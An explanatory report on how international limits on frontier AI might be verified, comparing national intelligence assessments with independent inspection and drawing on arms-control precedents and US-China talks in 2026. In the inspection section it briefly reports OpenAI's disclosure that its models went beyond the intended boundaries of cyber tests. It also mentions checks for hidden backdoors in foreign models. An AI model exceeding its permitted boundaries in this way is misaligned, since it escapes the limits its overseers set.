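# Checking What Advanced AI Systems Can Do: Independent Inspection and National Assessments

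## What would be checked, and who could check it

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. States have done this for decades with nuclear and chemical weapons, but they have almost no experience of doing it with artificial intelligence. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits what an AI system may be able to do. Governments have, however, started talking to each other about frontier AI, which means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. If those talks ever led to a limit, someone would have to check whether each state was complying.

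The checking could be done by a rival government using its own satellites, intercepts and testing laboratories, by inspectors who answer to a body that no single party controls, or by some mixture of the two. Who does it matters a great deal once one state accuses another of cheating and other governments have to decide whom to believe, though it may not matter much while everyone complies.

### What a limit could apply to

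Training compute is probably the easiest quantity to write into a treaty. It is the amount of calculation in a training run, the process that adjusts a large AI model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model performs well. Engineers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A treaty could ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP or require states to declare them.

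Compute appeals to people who think about verification largely because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, argues that frontier training needs very large amounts of computing, and that the amount has doubled about every six months for a decade. The chips sit in big data centres, which are easier to watch than data or algorithms, and they can't be copied the way files can. The brief adds that one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme would need only a few participants to cooperate.

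The Board concedes several objections. A developer can rent capacity in another country. Chips that can produce proof of how they were used, in a form rival states would trust, are not yet in place. Expert estimates for developing them range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible, which suggests that nobody really knows. Compute also only partly determines what a model can do. Two training runs of the same size can produce models of quite different ability, and as training methods improve, a run below the threshold may produce a model that once required a run far above it.

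A treaty could instead limit what people are worried about, which is a model's capability, or what it can do when someone tests it with serious effort. The difficulty would then be measuring the object rather than finding it. Scores depend on elicitation, which includes how testers prompt the model, what tools they give it and how much computing they let it use on each task. A high score on a sound test is good evidence that a model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A state that wanted to stay under the treaty's limit would have an obvious reason to put little effort into testing.

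Inspectors also cannot determine what a model can do by examining its inner workings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, because the techniques for understanding those workings are still inadequate. Arms control offers only limited help. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a comparison of AI with older treaties by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, notes that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector would therefore have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, rather than check whether a substance is present. The paper adds that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold. An agreed test could become outdated before diplomats could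 replace it.

The remaining option is to limit deployment, meaning who may use a model and for what. Some deployments are easy to see. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters (an open-weight model), any government can download the model and run its own tests, but by then it is too late to stop the deployment. A model offered to paying customers is also visible, but only from the outside. A model that a company or an army uses only internally may leave no public trace.

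### From evidence to accusation

People use "verification" loosely to cover three steps. Monitoring is collecting observations, such as satellite images, power readings, shipping records and test results. Verification in the narrow sense is using those observations to reach a finding of fact. A compliance judgement is deciding whether the facts amount to a breach of what the parties agreed.

If a data centre's power draw stays near its maximum for forty days, recording the draw is monitoring, while concluding that the data centre was training a model rather than answering users' requests is verification. The operator might then reply that it trained four separate models, each below the treaty's threshold. Whether four related runs count as one is a question of how to interpret the treaty, which power readings can't answer.

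The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification more broadly, as the ability of one party to "attest to the actions of another party", which is fine for a survey of techniques. The Board lists four sources of evidence: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that reports on its own use, and employees with legal protection if they speak out. Even if all four worked perfectly, they would not settle who decides that the result is a violation. An accuser can be right about how much electricity was used but wrong about the training run, or right about both but wrong about whether the rule was broken.

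### Who does the checking

First, each government could check for itself by making a national assessment, a finding it reaches with its own intelligence services or testing bodies. For weapons, much of the evidence has come from national technical means, a state's own remote collection by satellite, signals interception or seismic station. Several treaties protect these means from interference. For AI, a newer source is direct testing of models by government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A state could cite their findings about a rival's model if these bodies could obtain it.

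In reciprocal inspection, the parties send inspectors to each other's sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give the example of Votkinsk, a Soviet missile factory where thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, watching every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. These inspectors had a legal right to stand at the gate, which no satellite provides, but they still worked for one of the two parties.

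A treaty organisation's inspectors answer to an institution rather than to a party, as those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague do. In the strict sense, independent inspection means checking under agreed access, with no single party in control. The rules may allow a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a place that one party names as suspect. They may also provide for managed access, which lets a host shield secrets unrelated to what is being checked.

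Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at how often negotiators have chosen each kind of inspector, using the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They sorted inspectors into those sent by the parties, those from an organisation that the treaty created, and those from an existing organisation.

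| | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors sent by the parties | 95% | not given |
| Inspectors from an institution | 4.9% | 47.4% |

These percentages are almost certainly shares of mechanisms rather than treaties, though the post does not state which. No whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer comes to 4.9%. If each of the 99 mechanisms belongs to either a bilateral or a multilateral treaty, the only split that fits both institutional figures is 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. Counting mechanisms makes the percentages somewhat less impressive than they look, because one heavily inspected treaty can supply several mechanisms that were not chosen independently.

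The direction of the result is still clear, and the number of inspection arrangements needed explains it. Two parties need only two, one each way, but a hundred parties who all inspected one another would need 9,900. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This is plausible, but the counts can't establish it, because they record what negotiators chose, not whose account was believed when a party cheated. Even in multilateral treaties, fewer than half of the mechanisms (47.4%) relied on an institution's inspectors.

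Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring (cameras, seals, data links) at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means come from bilateral treaties. On this record, an AI deal between only the United States and China would look like a case for mutual visits and national collection. A deal among dozens of states would make an inspectorate much more likely.

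### Where matters stood in late 2026

The talks closest to this subject are between the United States and China. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of incidents such as security threats, according to Gulf News (*US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Their governments agreed to set up this notification channel and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

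The channel is a hotline for accidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Even with those details settled, each side would mainly learn what the other chose to report.

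On 10 November, Bessent went a little further and said that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This matters for a capability limit because two states can hardly agree on a maximum score before they agree on how to run the test. But a state can explain how it tests without showing anyone its results or its models. It is not publicly clear whether the exchange has begun.

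Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump announced the next day that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. There were no details of what the guardrails would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In an NBC interview relayed by the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump acknowledged that he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

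The most specific outcome concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. This is a deployment rule, as defined above, of the kind that is hardest to observe from outside. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes a more general line from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, which said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that they have yet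 to decide which operations count as major, so if one side accused the other of a violation, they would first have to argue about what they had agreed.

The United States also has a voluntary White House accord with AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December the companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. An external auditor offers more than most companies' own assurances do, but the companies hire the auditors themselves, and China is not a party to the accord.

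None of these arrangements sets an agreed limit on compute or capability, or gives foreign inspectors the right to inspect anything. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### An invented dispute

Since no real treaty exists, an imaginary one has to stand in for it. Suppose that two rival states, A and B, have agreed on two rules:

1. Each state declares every training run above 10^27 FLOP on its territory or by its companies.
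2. Each state gives notice before anyone under its jurisdiction deploys a model that scores above an agreed line on an agreed set of cyber tests, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems.

A now accuses B of breaking both, by carrying out a run above 10^27 FLOP without declaring it and by deploying a model above the cyber line without notice. B denies both accusations. A's evidence comes from its own intelligence services and testing body.

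The first rule resembles a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the owners of the computers confirm the notification before granting access. Analysts usually measure AI hardware in "H100-equivalents", which express a mixed stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. One H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If a run achieves 40% of that in practice, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, and 300,000 need a little over three months. A might well notice such a large industrial operation, but it would still not know what the chips were calculating. B could reply that they were serving customers, or that they carried out several smaller runs.

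The second accusation depends on two facts: that the model scored above the line and that B deployed it. B can say that its own testers ran the same tests and got a result below the line. Both reports could be honest if A's testers gave the model better tools or a larger computing budget. B can also say that a model used only by B's security service has not been "deployed".

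## The case for relying on national assessments

In the invented dispute, everything A knows about B's training run and model comes from A's own agencies. Some people think A would also rely on its own agencies in a real dispute, whatever a treaty provided, and that this would leave A in a better position than it sounds. Their argument depends on how much an agency can learn about a rival's AI when the rival has agreed to nothing.

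### What a government can collect without consent

Satellites give the most direct evidence of computing. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that commercial satellites can resolve objects less than a metre across, enough to spot specialised cooling units. Infrared sensors can detect heat from the chips. Small sites are harder to find. An analyst can roughly estimate how many chips a site could hold from its cooling equipment and electrical substation. But the roof looks much the same whatever the chips are doing, so images reveal next to nothing about capability. They are only slightly more informative about intent. Wasil and colleagues list pumping waste heat into a large body of water as a way to hide a data centre, but it may just be a cheap way to cool one.

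Electricity use can narrow the estimate somewhat. An H100, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. If B had newer chips that did twice as much work per watt, it could reach the invented treaty's limit on the same 140 megawatts in 145 days instead of 290. A would need to know which chips B had to interpret the power reading. It would also have to get the reading. Wasil and colleagues expect a government to do this by stealing grid data or using its own measuring devices, and they warn that B could hide its electricity use by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

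Customs and payment records help identify the chips. If a region imports far more processors than its declared data centres need, the surplus suggests undeclared computing and perhaps a plan to use it, but it could also be a cloud company's stock for next year. The surplus does not show what any model can do. Shell companies and middlemen can also make the records point to the wrong country. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, anyone who relied on Nvidia's sales by country would have counted too many chips in Singapore and too few in China.

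Intercepted communications are much better evidence of intent than photographs. For example, A might intercept a message in which a manager at B's laboratory tells engineers to split one training run into four so that each stays below the threshold. Intercepts may also include job schedules, which are evidence of computing use, and internal test scores, which are evidence of capability. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that US agencies collect intelligence on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leads, the laboratories' IT systems and chip companies. But intercepts arrive in fragments and can mislead. Managers exaggerate to their superiors, engineers use shorthand that outsiders misread, and a rival that discovers a tap can feed it false material.

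A human source can explain what the fragments mean. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, argues that the CIA officers who recruit such sources need basic training in AI, because an officer who hears about extreme ultraviolet lithography (a step in making advanced chips) may not realise it is worth reporting. He wants them to collect information on the performance of frontier models, security at laboratories and evasion of export controls, so a well-placed agent could cover computing, capability and intent at once. He also thinks some AI researchers would talk because their own work frightens them.

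However, Mulligan expects AI to make spying harder in other ways. A language model can help a fabricator invent plausible reports, with documents and photographs to support them, and cameras with facial recognition make secret meetings riskier. Fabrication did damage even before AI. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball misled American intelligence before the 2003 war. Insiders might also come forward without being recruited. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. But an engineer who informed on a secret state programme would risk much more than losing her job.

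Companies and universities make a lot of information public. Research papers may state how much compute a training run used and how well the model scored, and job adverts hint at what a laboratory plans to build. But companies may exaggerate to impress investors, and they have become less open. IFP notes that OpenAI published the design, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that disclosure across the industry is now minimal. A lack of publications used to be informative too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Today companies withhold research for commercial reasons, so an analyst can conclude much less from its absence.

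Finally, a government can test models its rival releases, which provides the most direct evidence of capability it can get without consent. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI, which is part of the US standards institute NIST, evaluated it that same month, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

Analysts can also estimate a released model's training compute, usually by counting six operations per parameter for each training token (a word or part of a word). Moonshot reported that the underlying Kimi K2 model uses 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. This gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a 300th of the limit in the invented treaty. But the token count is Moonshot's own figure, and the estimate leaves out the further training that turned the base model into the "Thinking"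 version.

Testing a released model reveals very little about intent, and a laboratory may keep a better model unreleased. The tester's framing also matters. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that CAISI reported a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while independent measurements showed that the gap was roughly constant.

A government acting alone can learn a fair amount about a rival's computing. It can learn what the rival's AI systems can do mainly when the rival publishes a model, and what the rival intends mainly through spying.

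### Why its advocates prefer it

The first advantage of national assessments is that they don't need B's permission. Inspectors can go only where the rules allow, and a state that plans to cheat is unlikely to declare the site where it would do so. IFP makes a similar point about devices that report how chips are being used. They help only if each side is confident that the other has no large undeclared data centre, and finding one is work for intelligence agencies.

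Governments also already have intelligence agencies, while an international inspectorate would take time to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, but its inspectors did not start work until 1997. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by around eight months, so a four-year wait would cover several generations of models. Technical means of verification may also not be ready in time, since IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on them, by some optimistic measures. If governments made a deal soon, IFP expects that intelligence agencies would probably have to play a large part in certifying that the other side was complying.

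Finally, advocates argue that A's government should judge whether B's secret model could break into A's power grid, because A's citizens would suffer if the judgement were wrong. They say it should not have to wait for an international board on which B, or an ally of B, has a vote.

The point about undeclared sites is hard to dispute, at least if "reach" means noticing a site rather than getting inside it. The point about speed is less clear-cut, because analysts can argue for months about a satellite photograph that took an instant to capture. The point about who decides gives A a reason to trust its own agencies, but it gives a third country, C, no reason to trust them. IFP wants the government to develop verification technology alongside its intelligence work. It compares monitoring foreign compute to the way US agencies track nuclear material to support investigations by the International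 Atomic Energy Agency.

### The 1972 agreements

States have relied on national collection alone before. On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend two sites with at most 100 interceptor launchers each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The SALT Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Neither agreement provided for inspectors, whom Moscow had long regarded as spies.

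Both texts contain the same three rules, in Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement:

1. Each party checks compliance with its own national technical means, used consistently with international law.
2. Neither party interferes with the other's means.
3. Neither party deliberately conceals things in a way that impedes this checking.

The third rule did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep doing so. The ABM Treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise doubts in private.

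The arrangement worked as well as it did largely because the negotiators limited things that satellites could count. Missile silos are large and take a long time to dig. The 1972 agreements did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which nobody could count from orbit. Detection did not end arguments, though. American intelligence found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it violated the ABM Treaty.

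In an AI treaty, data centres would be most like missile silos, while a model's capability would be more like the warheads. Wasil and colleagues suggest that commitments like those in the later START nuclear treaties could protect satellite monitoring of data centres and provide for data exchanges. The parties could promise not to blind each other's satellites, disguise large data centres, or hide their heat.

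Such rules would be harder to extend to communications. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, prohibited each side from encrypting the signals from its missile tests where this impeded verification. That was reasonable for missile tests, but data centres routinely encrypt their customers' traffic, and no government is likely to order them to stop. The 1972 rules also did not protect spies. Wasil and colleagues use "national technical means" broadly enough to include whistleblowers and financial intelligence, but a non-interference rule on the 1972 model would mostly protect satellites and other remote sensors. In the invented dispute, it would therefore help A much more with the accusation about the size of B's training run than with the one about what B's model can do.

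### Watching without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate every other state. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would be just as bad for its rivals. Rivals would therefore have good reason to stop such a project before it succeeded.

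According to the paper, they would also have the means. Spies could watch the project, and insiders or hackers could quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, a rival could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling or, as a last resort, bomb the building. Since every government knows this, none should make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and claims that it already describes the position of the great powers. To keep the situation stable, the paper recommends that states make clear which projects would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate, and that they build large data centres away from cities.

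The critics' main reply is that a state can't observe what it would need to. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, retaliation is triggered by an attack, which is hard to miss. Here the trigger would be an unfinished model's approach to some level of capability inside a rival's laboratory, which outside intelligence collection is poor at detecting. Better training methods could also bring the model to that level without any new buildings. A government might act too late if it waited for proof, or attack a harmless project if it acted on suspicion.

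Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spying on AI projects to be relatively easy, and deterrence does not require certain detection, since a government may hold back if it thinks it will probably be caught. Their expectation is plausible for an enormous project in one place, but less convincing for work spread over many sites or for a breakthrough in software. A mistake is also much more serious than under a treaty, because a government can apologise for a false accusation but can't undo an attack on a data centre.

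### What the United States has

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives several agencies a role in assessing foreign AI. It recommends that the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI and White House offices together collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects that matter for national security. It also calls for the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to regularly compare how far rival security services have adopted AI, and for CAISI to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems. *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, from Investing News Network, reported that CAISI had received a similar mandate in June 2025, which included looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models and working with the intelligence agencies. When CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese developer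 DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the plan and called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. These tasks concern competition and security, and the plan does not include checking compliance with a treaty, though the agencies might use the same skills to do so.

The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, will head it, alongside officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Its first product will be a report, due within 120 days, on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's role. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure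 America dominates in AI*, the charter also calls for a review of how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. Clayton's position could make it easier to bring intelligence into AI policy, but none of the force's tasks made public so far involves checking whether another country is keeping an agreement.

IFP would go much further. It recommends that the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology, with staff in one place, shared computer systems and common leadership. Its analysts would see all the raw intelligence on Chinese technology from intercepts and human sources, and would warn when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk or when somebody was breaking commitments. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and how they use it, using satellites,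 infrared sensors, intercepts, agents and an accounting of the chip supply. How much of this the agencies already do is secret.

More is publicly known about the testing side, which is small. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. IFP asks for at least $84 million and had earlier proposed a staff of 184.

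UK AISI has considerably more funding than CAISI. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. In November, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, put the funding ratio at about eight. That implies an annual budget of between $60 million and $80 million for UK AISI. Whichever figure is right, the British government spends far more on testing frontier models than the US government does, even though most of those models are made in the US.

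CAISI also has problems that money wouldn't solve. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent leader. Transformer reports that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. According to the Associated Press, a White House office recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen. An unpublished finding from an office that reports to the White House would be weak evidence if the United States ever had to persuade other governments that a Chinese model had crossed a line.

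### What is known of China's equivalents

Much less is public about the Chinese side. China's nearest counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes rather than a government agency with its own testing staff. One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to the industry ministry and publishes safety tests of AI models. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires companies to complete a security assessment before offering generative AI services that could sway public opinion. Chinese officials therefore see a good deal of their own companies' technology, but assessing a rival's technology is a different task.

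The Ministry of State Security and the armed forces presumably do that work, as their American counterparts do, but China doesn't publish what they spend on it or what they find. Their testers also have less access to American models than CAISI has to Chinese ones. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can test them on its own computers for as long as it likes. The leading American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China. A Chinese tester would have to use them through a foreign account or an intermediary, and the developer could cut off access at any time.

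## The case for independent international inspection

A treaty inspector would have a legal right to enter an American developer's building, which a Chinese tester using a foreign account does not have. Supporters of independent inspection think this right would produce better evidence than remote collection does, and evidence that more governments would accept. The quality of that evidence would depend on what inspectors could do inside, and some of the methods they would need do not work yet.

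### An inspection from start to finish

Suppose A, B and several dozen other states have signed the hypothetical treaty and set up an agency to inspect compliance. A team from the agency is visiting B's largest AI developer.

B would already have sent the agency a declaration listing its large data centres, the chips in each, and every training run above 10^27 FLOP. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses. One is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear plant reports the type, quantity, location and form of all its nuclear material. An AI version would list chips, servers, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and the agency receiving it would keep it confidential. This needs no new technology, but Krawec rates its feasibility as low because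 no body has the power to demand such a list.

The inspectors would then count the chips. At eight chips to a server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers, so the team would probably open a random sample and compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. They would install cameras and seal the racks so the count stayed valid after they left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and many small sites may soon be able to train a model together.

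The computing logs are much harder to check. B would give the inspectors a record of what its chips had done, and the inspectors would try to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a secret training run. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 694 million H100-hours. If B had 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would provide 876 million hours a year, and the inspectors could rule out a secret run of that size within the year by confirming innocent uses for just over a fifth of those hours. If B had a million, the inspectors would have to confirm about 92%. The accounting is therefore hardest in the states with the most computing, which are also the states that others worry about most.

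To confirm the logs, inspectors could rerun randomly chosen segments of the recorded work and compare the results. If B had a million H100-equivalents and had disguised one secret run as ordinary work, about 8% of its log would be false. A random sample of 40 equal segments would then have about a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. Rerunning the segments would be harder than choosing them, and still needs research. B would have to hand over code and data, and Scher and Thiergart note that this requires a data centre that every party trusts not to leak them. Repeating the same computation can also give slightly different results, and B could design code and data to pass the check.

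Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest letting groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside the group. This may be a simpler way to prevent large training runs, because inspectors would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor modifications to existing technology, though nobody has tested it against a state that was trying to cheat.

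The inspectors would also give B's declared model the agreed cyber tests. This step is possible now because testers already do this kind of work, but low scores would still be hard to interpret. Scher and Thiergart's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development and so has reason to be optimistic about verification. Yet MIRI's *Summary* of their work says that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. The tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests.

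A passing score would mean little if B tested one model and deployed another. The proposed remedy, which also needs research, is a trusted execution environment (a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved). It could compute a digital fingerprint of the model during the test and again when the model was in use. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even a small update to the model would change the fingerprint, so B's developer would have to either stop updating or accept frequent retesting.

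The inspectors would then interview staff, and could ask engineers separately which runs they had worked on and compare their answers with the logs. This is possible now, and it is one of the few steps that might reveal a site missing from B's declaration. It depends on engineers being willing to talk and inspectors being able to see them without a manager in the room.

Finally, the team would write its report, which also needs no new technology. A useful report would state how many chips the team counted, how much of the log it confirmed and what B had refused to show. Under most treaties, the member states, rather than the inspectors, would then judge compliance, including whether B's internal use of a model counted as deployment.

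### What is ready and what is not

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sort the available methods into six layers. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance largely on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records made by the chips themselves | States may not trust the chips' suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing | Needs research |
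| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings, to check that declared work adds up | Separate trusted computers must analyse the readings | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from insiders | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Possible now |
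| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Depends on how well people lie | Possible now |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties can't easily check it | In use now |

Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the three hardware layers until there is substantial progress on them. One of the three layers that are ready is national collection, which independent inspection is supposed to improve on. An inspectorate starting work now would therefore rely on counts, cameras, tests and conversations.

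In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They propose putting small, single-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centres and using a "mutually verified" data centre, one that all parties have examined, to check sensitive work without revealing it. But they expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years. This suggests it would be hard to verify the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions.

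Scher and Thiergart sound more confident about the near term, mainly because they allow inspectors more access. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that a treaty might cover even secret military and intelligence work, and that verification must protect those secrets. Both could be right, because inspectors could do a lot now in a state that showed them nearly everything, but few states would. The three reports are not fully independent of one another, since Miles Brundage and Aaron Scher are each an author of two.

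### Why inspection might be worth the trouble

Even with today's methods, an inspector can read the labels on B's chips, which no satellite can do. Inspection also gives an innocent state a way to defend itself. If B had carried out four separate runs, a sampled log and a set of interviews might persuade people in A, none of whom would believe a denial from B's government.

Supporters also argue that an agency's findings are harder to dismiss as partisan. B would have agreed to the procedure before anyone accused it, inspectors from several countries would sign the report, and the agency would have published its methods. Governments might still not believe the result, and B could say that the inspectors came from countries friendly to A or exceeded their mandate. But other governments could examine those objections, which are narrower than a claim that A's spies invented the evidence.

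The benefit would be greatest for countries like C, which has no imaging satellites and no institute that tests models. With an agency, C would receive the same report as A and could question the inspectors, rather than having to believe A, believe B or abstain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research and share AI's benefits as well as monitor safeguards. Only states that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while the dual-use goods covered by nuclear export rules have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. This concentration gives chip-importing states a reason to join, but it provides far less leverage over the states that make or design the chips.

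### The inspectorates that exist

The IAEA, founded in 1957, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Its inspectors are agency employees, though a state can reject individuals. Most of their visits are routine and follow from the state's safeguards agreement, so no one has to make an accusation first. According to Krawec, the agency then compares three kinds of information: what the state declared, what inspectors found, and other information, including open sources and tips from other governments. A database collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for their assigned countries. The agency draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

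The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors. They mostly make routine visits to declared sites, including commercial chemical plants, so the organisation has long experience of inspecting businesses with trade secrets. It also investigates alleged chemical attacks, and any member may request a challenge inspection.

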